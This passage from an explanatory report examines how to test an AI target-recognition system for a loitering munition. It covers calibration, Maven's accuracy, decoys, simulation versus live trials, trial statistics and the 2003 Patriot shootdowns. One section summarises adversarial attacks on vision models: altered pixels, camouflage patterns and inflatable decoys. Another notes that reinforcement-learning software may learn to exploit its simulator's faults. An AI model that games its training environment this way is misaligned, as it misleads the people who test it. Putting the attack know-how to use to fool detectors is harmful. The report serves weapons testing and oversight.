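Changed conditions can also reverse which of two models performs better. In *SULAND v2* (2026), a benchmark for software that spots landmines, the detectors rank differently on familiar images than on images with new terrain, light and viewpoints. An army that compared two bidders only on familiar images could buy the model that performs worse in new conditions. The most extreme result is in *Rethinking Evaluation of Infrared Small Target Detection* (2025), where one infrared detector scores 0.608 out of 1 on one set of images and 0.001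 on a set showing tiny ships from space.

### Whether the confidence scores mean anything

A model is calibrated if its confidence scores match how often it is right. Of the objects it labels "tank" with a score of about 90%, about 90% should be tanks. To check this, testers group these objects by score and count the tanks in each group. If the scores are too high in some condition, more objects that are not tanks will reach the score the munition requires to attack.

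Calibration is different from accuracy. In an area with 4 tanks and 60 other vehicles, a model that gave every vehicle a 6% chance of being a tank would be almost perfectly calibrated but useless for telling them apart. A model can also be calibrated on average but far too confident about vehicles under nets, so testers also have to check calibration separately for each condition.

The best-known failure of calibration in a military model is one that Major General Daniel Simpson, a senior US Air Force intelligence official, described in 2021. In a test, experimental target recognition software performed well on data from a sensor that viewed a single surface-to-surface missile at an oblique angle. When it received data from a different sensor, which viewed several missiles from almost directly above, it was right "maybe about 25 percent of the time", Simpson said, but its confidence in its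 answers was 90%.

In the original Defense One article, *This Air Force Targeting AI Thought It Had a 90% Success Rate*, the 90% is the software's own confidence, although people often retell the story as if everyone believed the model was 90% accurate. Simpson gives no figure for its accuracy before the change. His 25% figure refers to a test with a different sensor, though Air Force Times later described it as a result "in real conditions". The article doesn't give the number of images or define a correct answer. The sensor, the angle and the number of missiles changed together, so readers can't tell which of them caused the poor result. The case is a good example of false confidence but is little help in estimating how far accuracy usually falls.

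Engineers can often improve calibration by rescaling the scores against new images. The correction is reliable only for conditions like those in the images, so it would not have helped with an untested sensor.

### Maven and the human analysts

The most widely quoted comparison with human analysts is for the Maven Smart System, which grew out of Project Maven and suggests targets to military staff. Kane and Chaudhry report that in evaluations by the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps, the system identified objects correctly 60% of the time, compared with 84% for human analysts.

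They date the evaluations to 2024. The figures seem to go back to a Bloomberg article Manson published in February of that year, so at least some of the testing was probably earlier. The corps doesn't appear to have published its own account. *Building the Tech Coalition*, a study by CSET, a Georgetown University research centre, describes how the corps developed the system but leaves out the technical details because the system is still in use.

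The accounts of the evaluations leave out most of what a tester would want to know, such as which objects the corps used, how many, in what weather, and how long the analysts had. It is also unclear whether the 60% is recall or precision. In *How the U.S. Military Learned to Embrace AI Warfare*, a review of Manson's book, Kraus (2026) writes that more than half of Maven's early detections were wrong, which means its precision was below 50%. If the 60% is recall, readers can't tell from the two figures whether Maven improved.

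The figure for human accuracy also needs caution. Manson told The Wire China that the Maven team struggled to measure accuracy partly because it had no human baseline. The team also thought it unfair to compare software with analysts, because software can search far more territory than any analyst and then pass what it finds to a person to check.

Manson's reporting on changed conditions is more useful for the munition. When the military took models that worked in deserts to the Philippines, where the background was mostly green, their accuracy fell to 30% or lower. In Ukraine, where the models had trouble with snow and tanks, detection scores fell to 10–30%. The companies retrained the models on satellite images of Russian tank columns and the scores recovered, but this took time. These figures come from a reporter's interviews rather than published tests, though they fit the pattern Simpson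 described.

All these results come from earlier versions of the models. Kane and Chaudhry say nobody outside the programme can tell whether the gap between Maven and the analysts has closed, widened or reversed.

Pierson is much more positive, arguing that the technology is mature and the military is too slow to adopt it. But Pierson is mainly concerned with intelligence analysis, where knowing that an object is a tank or a truck is often enough. For the harder task of targeting, which the munition performs, Pierson accepts that the difference between a T-72 and a T-90 can matter, and that models need constant retraining as enemies modify their equipment.

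NGA has begun to make such testing more uniform. DefenseScoop (2024) reported that the agency had launched a pilot scheme to accredit models that analyse images. According to MeriTalk, the agency has since created formal criteria and a standard "model card", a short document that describes a model and its performance, and has accredited two models, one of them from Maven. A card with a single accuracy figure for a model like the munition's would have the same defect as the bottom line of the table above.

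### Objects the model has never met

No list of test conditions is complete. A committee advising the US Air Force says in the National Academies' *Test and Evaluation of DAF AI-Enabled Systems* (2023) that models in the field are certain to meet conditions missing from their training data and to behave in unexpected ways.

To test how the model handles unfamiliar objects, testers ask the developer to keep certain kinds of object, such as beet harvesters and snow groomers, out of the training set. They then count how often the model nominates these objects as targets. A model that has to choose from a fixed list of labels may pick the nearest one, which for a large machine on tracks could easily be "tank". The munition's model should instead give such an object a low score for every target.

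The test should also include wrecks. According to Manson, Maven's models in Ukraine couldn't tell intact tanks from tanks with their turrets blown off. A munition with the same weakness would be wasted on a wreck, and might kill people searching it for survivors.

When an unfamiliar object causes a mistake in the field, the National Academies committee wants the weapon to have recorded the data so that engineers can retrain the model and test it under both the old and new conditions.

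### Decoys, paint and altered images

Enemies will create unfamiliar objects on purpose. Trevithick (2026) reports in *Drones Are Creating New Opportunities For The U.S. Army* that deception is becoming a primary task for uncrewed vehicles in the US Army's plans, and other armies will probably plan to use them in the same way.

The easiest attack to test is an altered image file. Testers with a copy of the model can calculate which pixels to change so that it gives a different label, often without any change that a person would notice. A successful attack shows how small a change can alter the model's answer, and the Department of Defense counts this sensitivity among the challenges of testing AI. It doesn't prove that the weapon is easy to fool, because an enemy would find it hard to alter images inside a munition in flight.

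Paint is a more practical threat. In *Physical Adversarial Camouflage through Gradient Calibration and Regularization* (2025), researchers calculate a surface pattern that makes detectors miss a vehicle. Most earlier patterns became less effective when the light or weather changed, but this one stayed much more effective at night and in fog and rain. *In-the-Wild Camouflage Attack on Vehicle Detectors through Controllable Image Editing* (2026) reports a pattern designed to blend into a type of scene. To test whether the pattern depended on one location, the researchers pasted two camouflaged vehicles per scene type into five new backgrounds, some with fog, rain or a different season. The pattern still fooled the detectors. This test used edited pictures, but the researchers also ran physical experiments with a projector.

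Patterns like these lose fine detail at a distance. At 25 centimetres per pixel, the munition's camera would pick up only bold shapes. Published success rates are therefore weak evidence of how the patterns would affect the munition, and testers would have to paint them on some vehicles and fly its camera overhead at the right height.

Both studies try to hide vehicles, which would mostly cause the army to miss tanks. For bystanders, the greater danger is an attack that makes the model nominate something it shouldn't. Such an attack can be as simple as placing an inflatable tank beside a farmhouse, which requires no calculation. Testers should report missed tanks and false nominations separately, since a model might still detect tanks painted to fool it but mistake every inflatable decoy for a real one.

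Testers should also record what the attacking team knew about the model. A team with a full copy and six weeks to study it will find many more weaknesses than a team with no copy and one afternoon. The better-informed team is the more realistic stand-in for an enemy, who may recover the model from an unexploded munition.

### From the model to the munition

A model can pass all these tests and still fail in a weapon. In the podcast interview *Inside the Pentagon's AI War Machine* (Bateman and Manson, 2026), Manson describes an attempt to move Maven's software from satellite images onto drones. The software could sometimes recognise a Chinese destroyer, but the effort partly "fell flat" because fitting the software to many kinds of drone was difficult and the algorithms arrived late. Manson has also described boats with a single camera, where one drop of sea spray can interrupt tracking.

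The munition could have similar trouble because its airframe vibrates and its lens gets dirty. Its small processor may need a compressed version of the model, or may process only 5 images a second, compared with 20 on the developer's computer. Even if the model correctly labels a tank, the label doesn't show whose tank it is, whether a family is walking beside it, or whether the munition has worked out its position correctly.

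Testers can look for some of these faults without a launch. They can run the locked-away test images on the munition's processor, through the software that will handle the camera's output, and compare each label and score with those from the developer's computer. If the results differ, the earlier error rates no longer describe the model inside the munition, and testers have to measure them again on the real hardware.

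## How much testing is enough

Testers also need evidence that the whole munition stays within its assigned area, aborts when commanded and hits the target it aimed at. Methods that cover millions of situations depend on simplifying assumptions, and realistic methods cost too much to repeat often. The Department of Defense therefore advises testers to alternate between large batches of cheap tests and small numbers of accurate ones.

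### From simulation to live launches

Testers can start with simulation, in which a computer calculates the movements of the munition, the vehicles and the weather. If one computer can simulate a 20-minute search in 2 seconds, a thousand of them could run about 43 million searches a day. Each search costs almost nothing, though building the models is expensive, and the manufacturer may not want to hand over its software. Simulation is useful for testing how the engagement logic copes with combinations that nobody could stage, such as a dozen tanks leaving the box at once while a jammer blocks the abort link.

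Simulation is much weaker evidence about recognition. The model may react differently to a computer-drawn tractor than to a muddy real one. Testers can avoid drawing the tractor by giving the simulated model the error rates they measured on real pictures, but then the simulation can't reveal any mistake they didn't put in.

The next step is hardware-in-the-loop simulation, which the Golden Horde team used to check its corrected software. This puts the munition's own computer on a test bench, mainly to check whether decisions arrive in time. For example, a computer that takes 3 seconds to process a crowded road will break the rule that a dive must start within a second of the last sighting. The bench runs in real time, so it can run only 72 searches a day, and 5,000 searches would take about 70 days.

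A stand-in vehicle then carries the cameras and computer in flight. A small aircraft could search the box three times an hour, land and fly again the next day. The guidebook suggests starting with foam hobby aircraft, then moving to small drones and then to a modified fighter. These flights show how haze, glare and vibration affect the images, but the stand-in doesn't dive like the munition and may vibrate less.

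Finally, the army flies the munition itself on a range. In some flights it can pass over empty ground while its computer receives simulated buses and ambulances, so a wrong decision endangers nobody. In others it dives at remotely driven vehicles with an inert warhead. A real dive tests the whole system together, but it uses up a munition. At an assumed $50,000 each, 300 launches would cost $15 million, not counting the range, targets and staff.

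### Checking each method against the next

Testers check a cheap method's accuracy by repeating some of its cases with a more realistic one. According to the Department of Defense, a mismatch usually points to a flaw in the assumptions or models behind the cheap tests. Testers should fix the flaw and run the earlier batch again. Suppose the munition recognises tanks at 1,400 metres in the simulation but at only 1,100 metres on the stand-in aircraft, because vibration blurs the picture. Engineers would add the blur to the simulation and rerun every earlier test whose result depended on the longer distance.

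The guidebook tells testers to compare the spread of results as well as the average, because a simulation can match the average error in flight and still understate the largest errors. Suppose the munition's position error averages 40 metres both in simulation and in flight, but the largest error is 80 metres in simulation and 150 in flight. The safety margin at the edge of the box, which allows for an error of at most 100 metres, is then too small.

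Rare mistakes are harder to check. Suppose the simulation predicts that the model will mistake 2 in 10,000 other vehicles for tanks, and that testers run 30 real searches of 60 vehicles each, for a total of 1,800 sightings. At the predicted rate, there is a 70% chance of seeing no mistakes. If the true rate were five times higher, there would still be a 17% chance of seeing none, so a clean result would not rule that out. Testers can compare simulated and real flights on things that occur every time, such as confidence scores and recognition distances. It is reasonable to hope that a simulation that gets those right also gets the rare mistakes right, though rare mistakes can have causes of their own, such as a reflection that nobody modelled.

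The US Department of Defense's manual on operational testing, *DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024), treats simulation as a complement to live data. Before relying on a simulation, testers must verify and validate it and get it accredited, meaning that an official accepts it for a particular use. The manual doesn't yet cover reinforcement learning, in which software learns by trial and error, often in a simulator. Testing such software in the simulator where it learned would be a poor check, because it may have learned to exploit that simulator's faults.

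### AI agents in a real fighter

American researchers went through much of this sequence with the X-62A, an F-16 fighter modified so that experimental software can fly it. The work was part of Air Combat Evolution, a programme of DARPA, the Pentagon's advanced research agency. The AI agents first fought dogfights between simulated F-16s. They flew the real aircraft in December 2022, less than three years into the work, according to DARPA's *ACE Program's AI Agents Transition from Simulation to Live Flight* (2023). In remarks reprinted by I-Connect007, the programme manager, Lieutenant Colonel Ryan Hefron, reported no major problems but some differences from the simulated results.

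The team could respond to such differences quickly. The Air Force Research Laboratory reported that engineers could switch the aircraft from one set of algorithms to another in minutes, and Breaking Defense (2024) reported that they sometimes revised the flight control software within a day. They changed more than 100,000 lines of flight-critical software across 21 test flights, according to Edwards Air Force Base, where the aircraft flew.

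In September 2023 the X-62A flew against an F-16 with a human pilot. The team began with defensive manoeuvres, moved on to offensive ones, and finally flew the aircraft nose to nose. In a video quoted by DefenseScoop (2024), an officer said the two aircraft came within 2,000 feet of each other at 1,200 miles per hour. If that was their closing speed, they were just over a second apart.

Two safety pilots sat in the X-62A throughout and could disconnect the AI, but Defense News' *US Air Force stages dogfights with AI-flown fighter jet* (2024) reports that they never had to take over. According to DARPA's video, the aircraft also never broke the norms human pilots follow for safe flight. Programme officials declined to say how often the AI won. Hefron told Defense One (2024) that the purpose was to find a way to test such agents safely in air combat. The flights, which continued in 2024 according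 to DARPA's *ACE* page, are good evidence that this limited aim can be met.

The munition's testers could copy the gradual build-up and the quick software changes, but the munition cannot carry a safety pilot. Early flights could use a crewed stand-in aircraft, and later flights could use an inert warhead and a separate radio link for the range safety officer.

### Accidents with drone boats

In July 2025, during a US Navy test off California, a drone boat stalled unexpectedly. While officials tried to fix a software fault, a second boat hit it, vaulted over its deck and landed back in the water. David Jeans of Reuters, who reported the collision that August, also described an accident a few weeks earlier. A support boat was towing another drone boat when the drone suddenly accelerated and capsized the support boat. Rescuers pulled the captain from the water.

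A person with direct knowledge told Jeans that software failures and human error caused both accidents, including breakdowns in communication between the boats' own systems and outside autonomy software. The Navy and the two boatbuilders declined to comment. The Pentagon unit that had bought the technology paused a contract of almost $20 million with L3Harris, one of the software suppliers, but Jeans doesn't establish that L3Harris's software caused either accident.

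An earlier trial failed in a different way. In May 2025, the Navy was launching about 30 drone boats running Anduril software when the boats rejected their inputs and automatically idled. They became a hazard to other vessels, and crews spent the night towing them to shore. Law in Action's blog post *When Do You Know You Are a Clown?* retells this account from The Wall Street Journal's *'We Do Fail … a Lot'* (2025). The Navy said the exercise was handled safely.

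Stopping is a sensible default for one boat in open water, but it is dangerous in the path of another boat. Similarly, when several munitions fly at once, one that breaks off and heads for the disposal field may cross the path of another. Testers could look for this in simulation with several munitions, and then on a test bench that connects each company's software to the real control computer. Such a bench might also have revealed some of the boats' communication faults before the boats went out on the water, though the public accounts contain too little detail to tell which.

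Reuters documented other failures, which Anduril called "isolated examples" across hundreds of tests. Developers test products to find faults, so a few failures don't show that a product is bad. But testers need the exact number of both trials and failures to judge a weapon's reliability.

### The number of clean trials

Suppose each launch has a probability *p* of ending in an attack on the wrong object. If launches are independent, the chance that *n* of them all go well is $(1-p)^n$. The usual 95% upper limit is the value of *p* at which a clean series would happen only one time in 20:

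$$(1-p)^n = 0.05, \qquad \text{so} \qquad p \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

After 100 launches without a failure, testers can say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about 3%, but they can't say that it is zero. The limit is the natural logarithm of 20, which is about 3, divided by the number of launches. If a failure occurs, testers need a longer series to support the same claim.

| Rate to rule out | Trials needed with no failures | Trials needed with one failure |
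|---|---|---|
| 5% | 59 | 93 |
| 1% | 299 | 473 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 | About 4,740 |
| 6 in 10,000 | About 5,000 | About 7,900 |
| 1 in a million | About 3 million | About 4.7 million |

The munition's limit of 6 in 10,000 applies to each vehicle in each search, so a trial here is one vehicle sighting rather than one launch. That limit keeps wrong nominations near 1% in the box with 4 tanks and 60 other vehicles. The last row is the rate at which the risk of killing a bystander would fall from Serious to Medium under the Pentagon's safety standard. Testing to that rate would cost $150 billion at $50,000 a launch.

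The same arithmetic changes the conclusion from the recognition test in the previous section, where the model made 12 mistakes on 20,000 other vehicles. That is a rate of exactly 6 in 10,000, but the upper limit is almost 10 in 10,000. A test with that many vehicles would show a rate below 6 in 10,000 only if the model made no more than 6 mistakes.

A short test can also reject a good weapon. If the model's true error rate is 2 in 10,000, a third of the limit, it has only a 37% chance of getting through 5,000 sightings without a mistake. A test with 17,500 sightings that allows 5 mistakes is just as likely to reject a model at the limit, but it would pass the better model about 86% of the time, so a manufacturer that trusts its product should prefer the longer test.

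Testers have to choose the rule for passing before they start. If they plan 5,000 sightings but extend the test to 7,900 after seeing one mistake, a model whose error rate is exactly at the limit has two chances to pass. It will then pass about 8% of the time instead of 5%.

For the X-62A, 21 flights without a takeover would put the upper limit on the takeover rate at about 13% per flight. Even that limit is optimistic, because the software kept changing. If every flight used a new version, each version had only one trial. The flights were successful, but they were not intended to measure reliability.

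### Trials that are not independent or representative

The formula treats every trial as a separate draw, and real trials seldom are. Suppose the 5,000 sightings consist of 100 vehicles that the stand-in aircraft passed 50 times each. If the model has trouble with one particular tractor, it will probably have trouble with it on most passes. Survey statisticians correct for this with

$$n_{\text{effective}} = \frac{n}{1+(m-1)\rho}$$

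where *m* is the number of sightings per vehicle and *ρ* measures how alike their results are, from 0 for unrelated to 1 for identical. With a modest *ρ* of 0.1, the 5,000 sightings are worth about 850, and the upper limit rises from 6 to about 35 in 10,000. With a *ρ* of 1, they are worth only 100. The same happens when testers make all their flights in one week of good weather, or when a hundred launches share one batch of cameras.

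The trials also have to resemble the real use. A test range might have no harvesters, while in the war 1 in 100 of the other vehicles is one. If the model nominates a tenth of the harvesters, they alone would add 10 mistakes per 10,000 vehicles, which breaks the limit even if the model made no mistakes at the range. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, warned that test cases must be statistically representative of operational use, and that engineers had no way to predict a program's reliability in one environment from tests in another.

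Retraining the model also weakens the evidence from 299 launches without a failure, because those launches tested the old version. Testers can quickly run saved pictures through the new version, but repeating the launches is expensive.

### Why live trials can't prove very low rates

In the 1993 paper *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, NASA researchers Butler and Finelli calculated how long it would take to test software that may fail only once in a billion 10-hour missions. Running one copy until it failed would take 10 billion hours on average, or more than a million years. With 10,000 copies running at once, the wait would still be 114 years.

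Littlewood and Strigini reached a similar conclusion by a different argument. Observers who know only that a program has run for a given time without failing should give it about a 50% chance of running that long again without failing. After 1,000 hours without failure, for example, it has about an even chance of another 1,000. Observers could start with a more favourable belief, but to claim a million hours after testing for a thousand, they would have to believe in something close to a million from the start, and the tests would add very little support.

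The munition's requirements are far looser than those for the aircraft controls and similar systems in these papers. An army could afford 299 launches, and might afford 3,000 for a weapon it meant to buy in tens of thousands. It couldn't afford the 3 million that a one-in-a-million claim requires, or even 3,000 for each combination of season, terrain and enemy tactic.

Butler and Finelli allow an exception for systems that act rarely and that engineers can test quickly. If a program receives one input a day and each test takes a tenth of a second, testing it even to their billion-to-one standard would take only about 16 months. A simulated munition fits that description fairly well. But Littlewood and Strigini (2011), writing 18 years after their first paper, pointed out in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* that once computers make millions of tests practical, the main doubt becomes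 whether the test equipment and the check that marks each answer right or wrong can be trusted. They also rejected the idea, which other writers had read into their work, that one numerical limit applies to all systems.

### Getting more from fewer trials

Several techniques reduce the number of trials testers need. Each does so by assuming something that the plain count doesn't assume.

**Designed experiments** vary several conditions at once according to a plan. With seven conditions that have two settings each, such as day or night, net or no net, and parked or moving, testing every combination takes 128 flights. A standard design needs only 8, in which each setting occurs in four flights and each pair of settings from different conditions occurs together in two. Testers can then estimate the effect of each condition by comparing the average results for its two settings. But 8 flights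 can't separate the effect of one condition from the joint effect of two others. If nets and darkness hide the tank only in combination, testers may wrongly attribute the effect to wind. With 16 flights, they can separate single effects from paired ones, though they may not know which pair is responsible. Department of Defense regulations require this kind of statistical planning.

Such a design is an efficient way to find what affects performance, but it is much less useful for finding rare mistakes, because 16 flights will usually contain none. Testers learn more from the flights if they record a quantity, such as the confidence score the model gives each tractor, instead of just whether the munition attacked.

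**Automated searches** look for failures in simulation by finding where a small change in conditions produces a large change in behaviour, then concentrating further runs there. For the munition, the software might vary a tank's speed, its distance from the edge of the box and the age of the last sighting until the munition attacks outside the box instead of correctly breaking off. Testers can then fly that case. The method relies on the simulation being realistic near that boundary, and on failures occurring in regions that the software can gradually narrow down. It may miss a failure that depends on one odd reflection. The number of failures it finds also doesn't measure how often they will happen, because the search deliberately focuses on difficult cases.

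**Importance sampling** corrects for that. Testers oversample dangerous conditions and then give each failure less weight. If *f* is how often a case occurs in real use and *g* is how often the testers choose it, the estimated failure rate over *n* runs is

$$\hat{p} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{\text{failures}} \frac{f(x_i)}{g(x_i)}$$

Suppose 1% of vehicles other than tanks are tracked machines under nets, and the model mistakes 5% of these for tanks but makes no other mistakes. The overall error rate is 5 in 10,000, so 2,000 ordinary runs would contain about one mistake. If testers instead use netted machines in half of the 2,000 runs, they will see about 50 mistakes. Counting each as 0.01 ÷ 0.5, or one-fiftieth, of a mistake gives the correct rate of 5 in 10,000, and the estimate varies far less from one test to the next.

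This works only if the 1% is right. If netted machines are really 3% of the traffic, the true rate is 15 in 10,000. Testers also have to know where the danger is. Only 1,000 runs are left for all other vehicles, and even if every one is clean, the upper limit on their rate is still about 30 in 10,000. Importance sampling therefore measures a known danger well but is poor at showing that there are no others.

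**Formal verification** replaces trials with mathematical proof. In one form, model checking, a computer goes through every state that a system can reach. The engagement logic can be described by its four modes (searching, tracking, diving and breaking off), the 1,200 seconds on its clock, whether an abort has arrived and whether the target is inside the box. That gives 19,200 combinations, and a computer can check that none of them allows a dive to start after the deadline, which no number of flights could prove.

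However, the proof covers only the description, and Littlewood and Strigini stress that the description may not match the real product. If the clock runs slow in the cold, the munition can attack late without breaking the proven rule. The technique also gets much harder as systems grow. The recognition model presents a more basic problem, because nobody can write down exactly which arrangements of pixels are a tank. Littlewood and Strigini complained in 2011 that engineers didn't record how often a "proved" property later turned out to be false, so it is hard to know how much confidence a proof deserves.

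To make a **performance growth curve**, testers plot the failure rate as engineers fix each fault, fit a curve and extend it to predict the rate after the latest repair. This assumes that the conditions stay the same and that repairs generally work. Littlewood and Strigini analysed test data from a command and control system and found that total testing time grew almost twelvefold between the 40th and the 130th failure, while the expected time to the next failure grew less than fourfold. Engineers had found the frequent faults first, and the remaining ones took longer to appear.

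The curves look even less helpful when the required reliability is extremely high. Butler and Finelli used results from a program whose chance of failure per input fell from 98% after the first repair to 0.08% after the sixth. On that trend, engineers would have to remove 23 bugs to meet the billion-to-one standard, and finding the last would take about 340,000 years. For the munition, the greater worry is that a smooth curve would hide a round of retraining that fixed its errors with harvesters but made it worse at handling buses.

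### A test budget for the munition

The Pentagon's manual tells operational testers to define what counts as adequate. It suggests measuring how much the test data differ from the training data and how well they match the place where troops will use the system. It doesn't specify a number of trials, so a programme office has to make its own plan. The office can save a lot of money by testing each claim in the cheapest way that could prove it wrong.

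| Claim | Main evidence | Main remaining doubt |
|---|---|---|
| No dive starts after the deadline. | A proof of the clock rule, bench runs with restarts and late nominations, and a few flights | The real clock may differ from the description. |
| The model mistakes fewer than 6 in 10,000 other vehicles for tanks. | 20,000 sightings from a stand-in aircraft, with no more than 6 mistakes | The war may bring vehicles and places that the flights missed. |
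| Fewer than 5% of launches end in a wrong attack. | 59 live launches without one | The launches may share weather, crews or a production batch. |
| Fewer than 1% of launches end in a wrong attack. | Millions of simulated launches, which testers compare with the 59 live ones | The simulation may leave out the cause of a rare mistake. |

The second claim is easier to test than it looks, because an unarmed aircraft can record tractors and buses without a firing range. At 60 vehicles a search and three searches an hour, it would collect 20,000 sightings in about 111 hours. Flying over ordinary countryside in several regions would provide many different vehicles rather than the same 60. The army would have to stage smoke, decoys and military ambulances, which the aircraft would not encounter on these flights.

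The difference between the last two claims matters most to readers of the results, because the live launches support the 5% claim, while the 1% claim also depends on trusting a simulation. Testing the 1% claim directly would take 240 more clean launches and cost another $12 million at the assumed price. That may be worth paying for a weapon that an army will use thousands of times near villages.

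Repeating the same kind of launch soon adds less information. A second batch of 59 launches without a failure would lower the upper limit on the failure rate from 5% to 2.5%, and a third would lower it to 1.7%, though each batch would cost the same. If most earlier launches were by day, the army would probably learn more by running the third batch at night.

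## Testing the operator and the system together

Live launches show how often the munition would attack the wrong object if nobody intervened. An army may accept a higher error rate because it expects the operator to stop some of those attacks. That is reasonable only if tests show that operators notice errors, such as a bus selected as a target, and stop the attack in time.

Approval records alone can't show whether an operator checks each attack before approving it. As Richard and colleagues point out, approval rates rise both when a system becomes more reliable and when approval becomes routine. An operator who approves 99 attacks in 100 may have checked all of them or none. To find out, testers need to know which attacks were wrong, and the simplest way is to plant the errors themselves.

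### What the display has to show

Directive 3000.09 requires the displays and controls on autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons to be readily understandable to trained operators, for example by clearly indicating what the operator has to do and what the system will do. They must also give transparent feedback on the system's status and come with clear procedures for activating and deactivating its functions. The Department of Defense requires senior officials to verify all this before fielding, and the service that owns the weapon must certify its operators' training.

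If the munition's display shows "tracking", the operator can't tell whether the munition is waiting for permission or about to dive. "Diving in 4 seconds unless you abort" would be much clearer. Status matters most when the link fails. If a jammer cuts the link and the screen keeps the last picture, the operator may be looking at a minute-old picture of an empty road. The display should show how old the picture is and whether an abort would get through.

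"Readily understandable" is hard to test as worded. In its September 2025 guidebook, the Department of Defense recommends measuring how well operators perceive a situation, understand it and predict what will happen next. Testers could blank the screen during an exercise and ask the operator where the munition is, whether the link works and what the munition is about to do. If a quarter of trained operators answer the last question wrong, the display needs more work, even if they like it.

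### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

Patriot is the US Army's main system for shooting down aircraft and missiles. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, Patriot units shot down two friendly aircraft, killing two British aircrew and one American. The system classified targets using rules written by programmers rather than learned from training data, but its crews had much the same job as the munition's operator, supervising a machine that was usually right.

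The first aircraft was a British Tornado returning to its base in Kuwait in the early hours of 23 March, local time. As it began its descent, a Patriot computer classified it as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars. The Patriot crew saw the symbol for such a missile coming straight at them. Their equipment sent the aircraft an IFF query ("identification friend or foe", a radio signal that friendly aircraft answer automatically) and got no reply, so they fired.

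The British inquiry, summarised in the Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004), found many contributory factors. The classification rules were very broad because programmers had based them on the many anti-radiation missiles available worldwide, when they should have used the known threat from Iraq. The Tornado's IFF had a fault, probably in its power supply, that the cockpit may not have shown. The battery had not loaded the codes for a second, unencrypted IFF mode that all coalition aircraft used. The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so it could reach its headquarters only by radio through a neighbouring battery.

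The crew therefore had little to check the computer against. Waiting would probably have saved the Tornado, because the computer would have reclassified the aircraft as its flight path changed. But the army had taught its crews to react quickly, fire early and trust the system, and their training had not focused on false alarms.

Accounts differ on how long the crew had. The Ministry of Defence gives about one minute. John Hawley, an engineering psychologist who led a US Army study of the shootdowns, gives less than 10 seconds in *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot* (2007). They may have measured from different moments, but neither explains the figure. The difference matters to a tester because a crew can call another unit in a minute but could hardly do so in 10 seconds.

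DVIDS's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004) reports that American investigators concluded the crew had fired in "perceived self-defense" and within the rules of engagement. The British inquiry agreed that the crew had followed those rules, but listed them among the causes of the shootdown.

After this, commanders added a human check. They left Patriot in automatic mode but put the launchers on standby, so none could fire until someone made them ready again. According to *Patriot Wars* (Hawley, 2017), radar interference on 2 April produced a false ballistic missile track. An officer at the battalion command post gave the order "Bring your launchers to ready", meaning only that the batteries should prepare. Because the batteries were in automatic mode, the first available launcher fired. The interceptor searched for the missile, found a US Navy F/A-18 instead,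 and killed its pilot.

US Central Command's account differs on whether anyone meant to fire. According to its summary, reported in The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004), two batteries and a command centre all mistook the jet for a missile. Each one's report made the others "increasingly confident", and the command centre then ordered the launch of two missiles. If Central Command is right, the operators treated agreement between two batteries as confirmation, although batteries with the same kind of radar and software can easily make the same mistake.

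The Defense Science Board (2005), a Pentagon advisory panel, reviewed the whole campaign. Patriot engaged all nine ballistic missiles that threatened the areas it was defending, eight of them successfully and the ninth probably so. Coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties. The two shootdowns amount to about 1 in 20,000 sorties, but they were 2 of Patriot's 11 engagements, or 18%. The munition has the same problem in a field with few tanks and many tractors, where even a low rate of mistaking tractors for tanks can make tractors a large share of the targets it attacks.

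The board found that Patriot's largely automatic operation would work well in a heavy missile attack but was poorly suited to a sky full of friendly aircraft. It also found that the encrypted IFF system had performed very poorly, as it had in many earlier exercises, and that a battery could be "very much alone" on the battlefield. It called for more operator control, with new software, displays and training to support it.

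Some of these causes were easier to catch early than others:

| Cause | When someone could have caught it | How |
|---|---|---|
| The rules for an anti-radiation missile also fitted a descending aircraft. | Design | Run recorded flights of friendly aircraft through the rules. |
| The cockpit may not have shown the IFF power failure. | Design | Cut each power supply on the ground and look for a warning. |
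| "Ready" meant "fire" in automatic mode. | Design, or a test with real crews | Have a commander order crews to prepare without firing. |
| The battery lacked IFF codes and communications. | Operational testing, and a check before deployment | Remove the equipment during an exercise and see whether the crew still fires. |
| Crews had not learned to recognise false alarms. | Mainly training | Put friendly aircraft that resemble missiles into the simulator. |

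Testers had caught one of them. Hawley reports that a series of operational tests before the war showed Patriot misclassifying aircraft and missiles. The developers assumed that operators would make up for the errors, but nobody tested whether they could. Evaluators often attributed such problems to training, to be fixed later, and the army mostly never fixed them. This was partly because programme managers had to produce a repair plan for any fault in the equipment, but nobody had to produce one when a test revealed a fault in training.

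Even after the war, an operational test of improved Patriot software produced more simulated attacks on friendly aircraft. The crews in that test were badly prepared, which made it hard to judge the software. Hawley uses the term "hollow test" for events like this, which meet the testing requirement but teach people little about the system.

Hawley had warned the army about automatic mode in 1992, so he is partly judging his own prediction. But the British inquiry and the Defense Science Board also criticised how crews had learned to trust the system.

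### Automation bias

Automation bias means relying on an automated system more than its performance justifies. It can lead operators to stop watching for errors or to accept a recommendation that other information contradicts. It is hard to diagnose from a single accident, because an operator whose system has been right 99 times in 100 has good reason to follow it and will sometimes be wrong without being biased.

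Experiments give clearer evidence, at least about the direction of the effect. In the research that Richard and colleagues review, more automation improves routine performance and often lowers workload, but it also makes people less aware of the situation and worse at recovering when the automation fails. People who supervise remote vehicles do better mainly when they have more time to step in, which often matters more than their experience, and worse when they have to watch several vehicles at once under time pressure.

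Explanations from the system sometimes reduce overreliance, but they can also increase it, particularly if they take effort to follow or make a wrong answer sound plausible. A display that labels a harvester "tank: tracks and barrel detected" might persuade an operator who would have doubted the word "tank" alone.

Richard and colleagues don't give effect sizes, and much of this research concerns people supervising vehicles, ships and robots rather than weapons. The research is good evidence that the munition's operators will miss some errors, but an army can't use it to predict whether they will miss 5% or 50%. Kane and Chaudhry want independent test centres to measure how carefully operators check a system's output at the speed of real operations.

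The Defense Science Board's remedy was to give operators more control, but Hawley doubts that people can supervise automation reliably at all, because they are bad at staying alert when nothing happens for hours. The general who commissioned his study described the job as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". More control would probably have helped the officer who gave the "ready" order. It would have been much less help to the crew that fired on the Tornado, who already had the authority to hold fire but no good reason to think they should.

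### Lavender and the 20-second review

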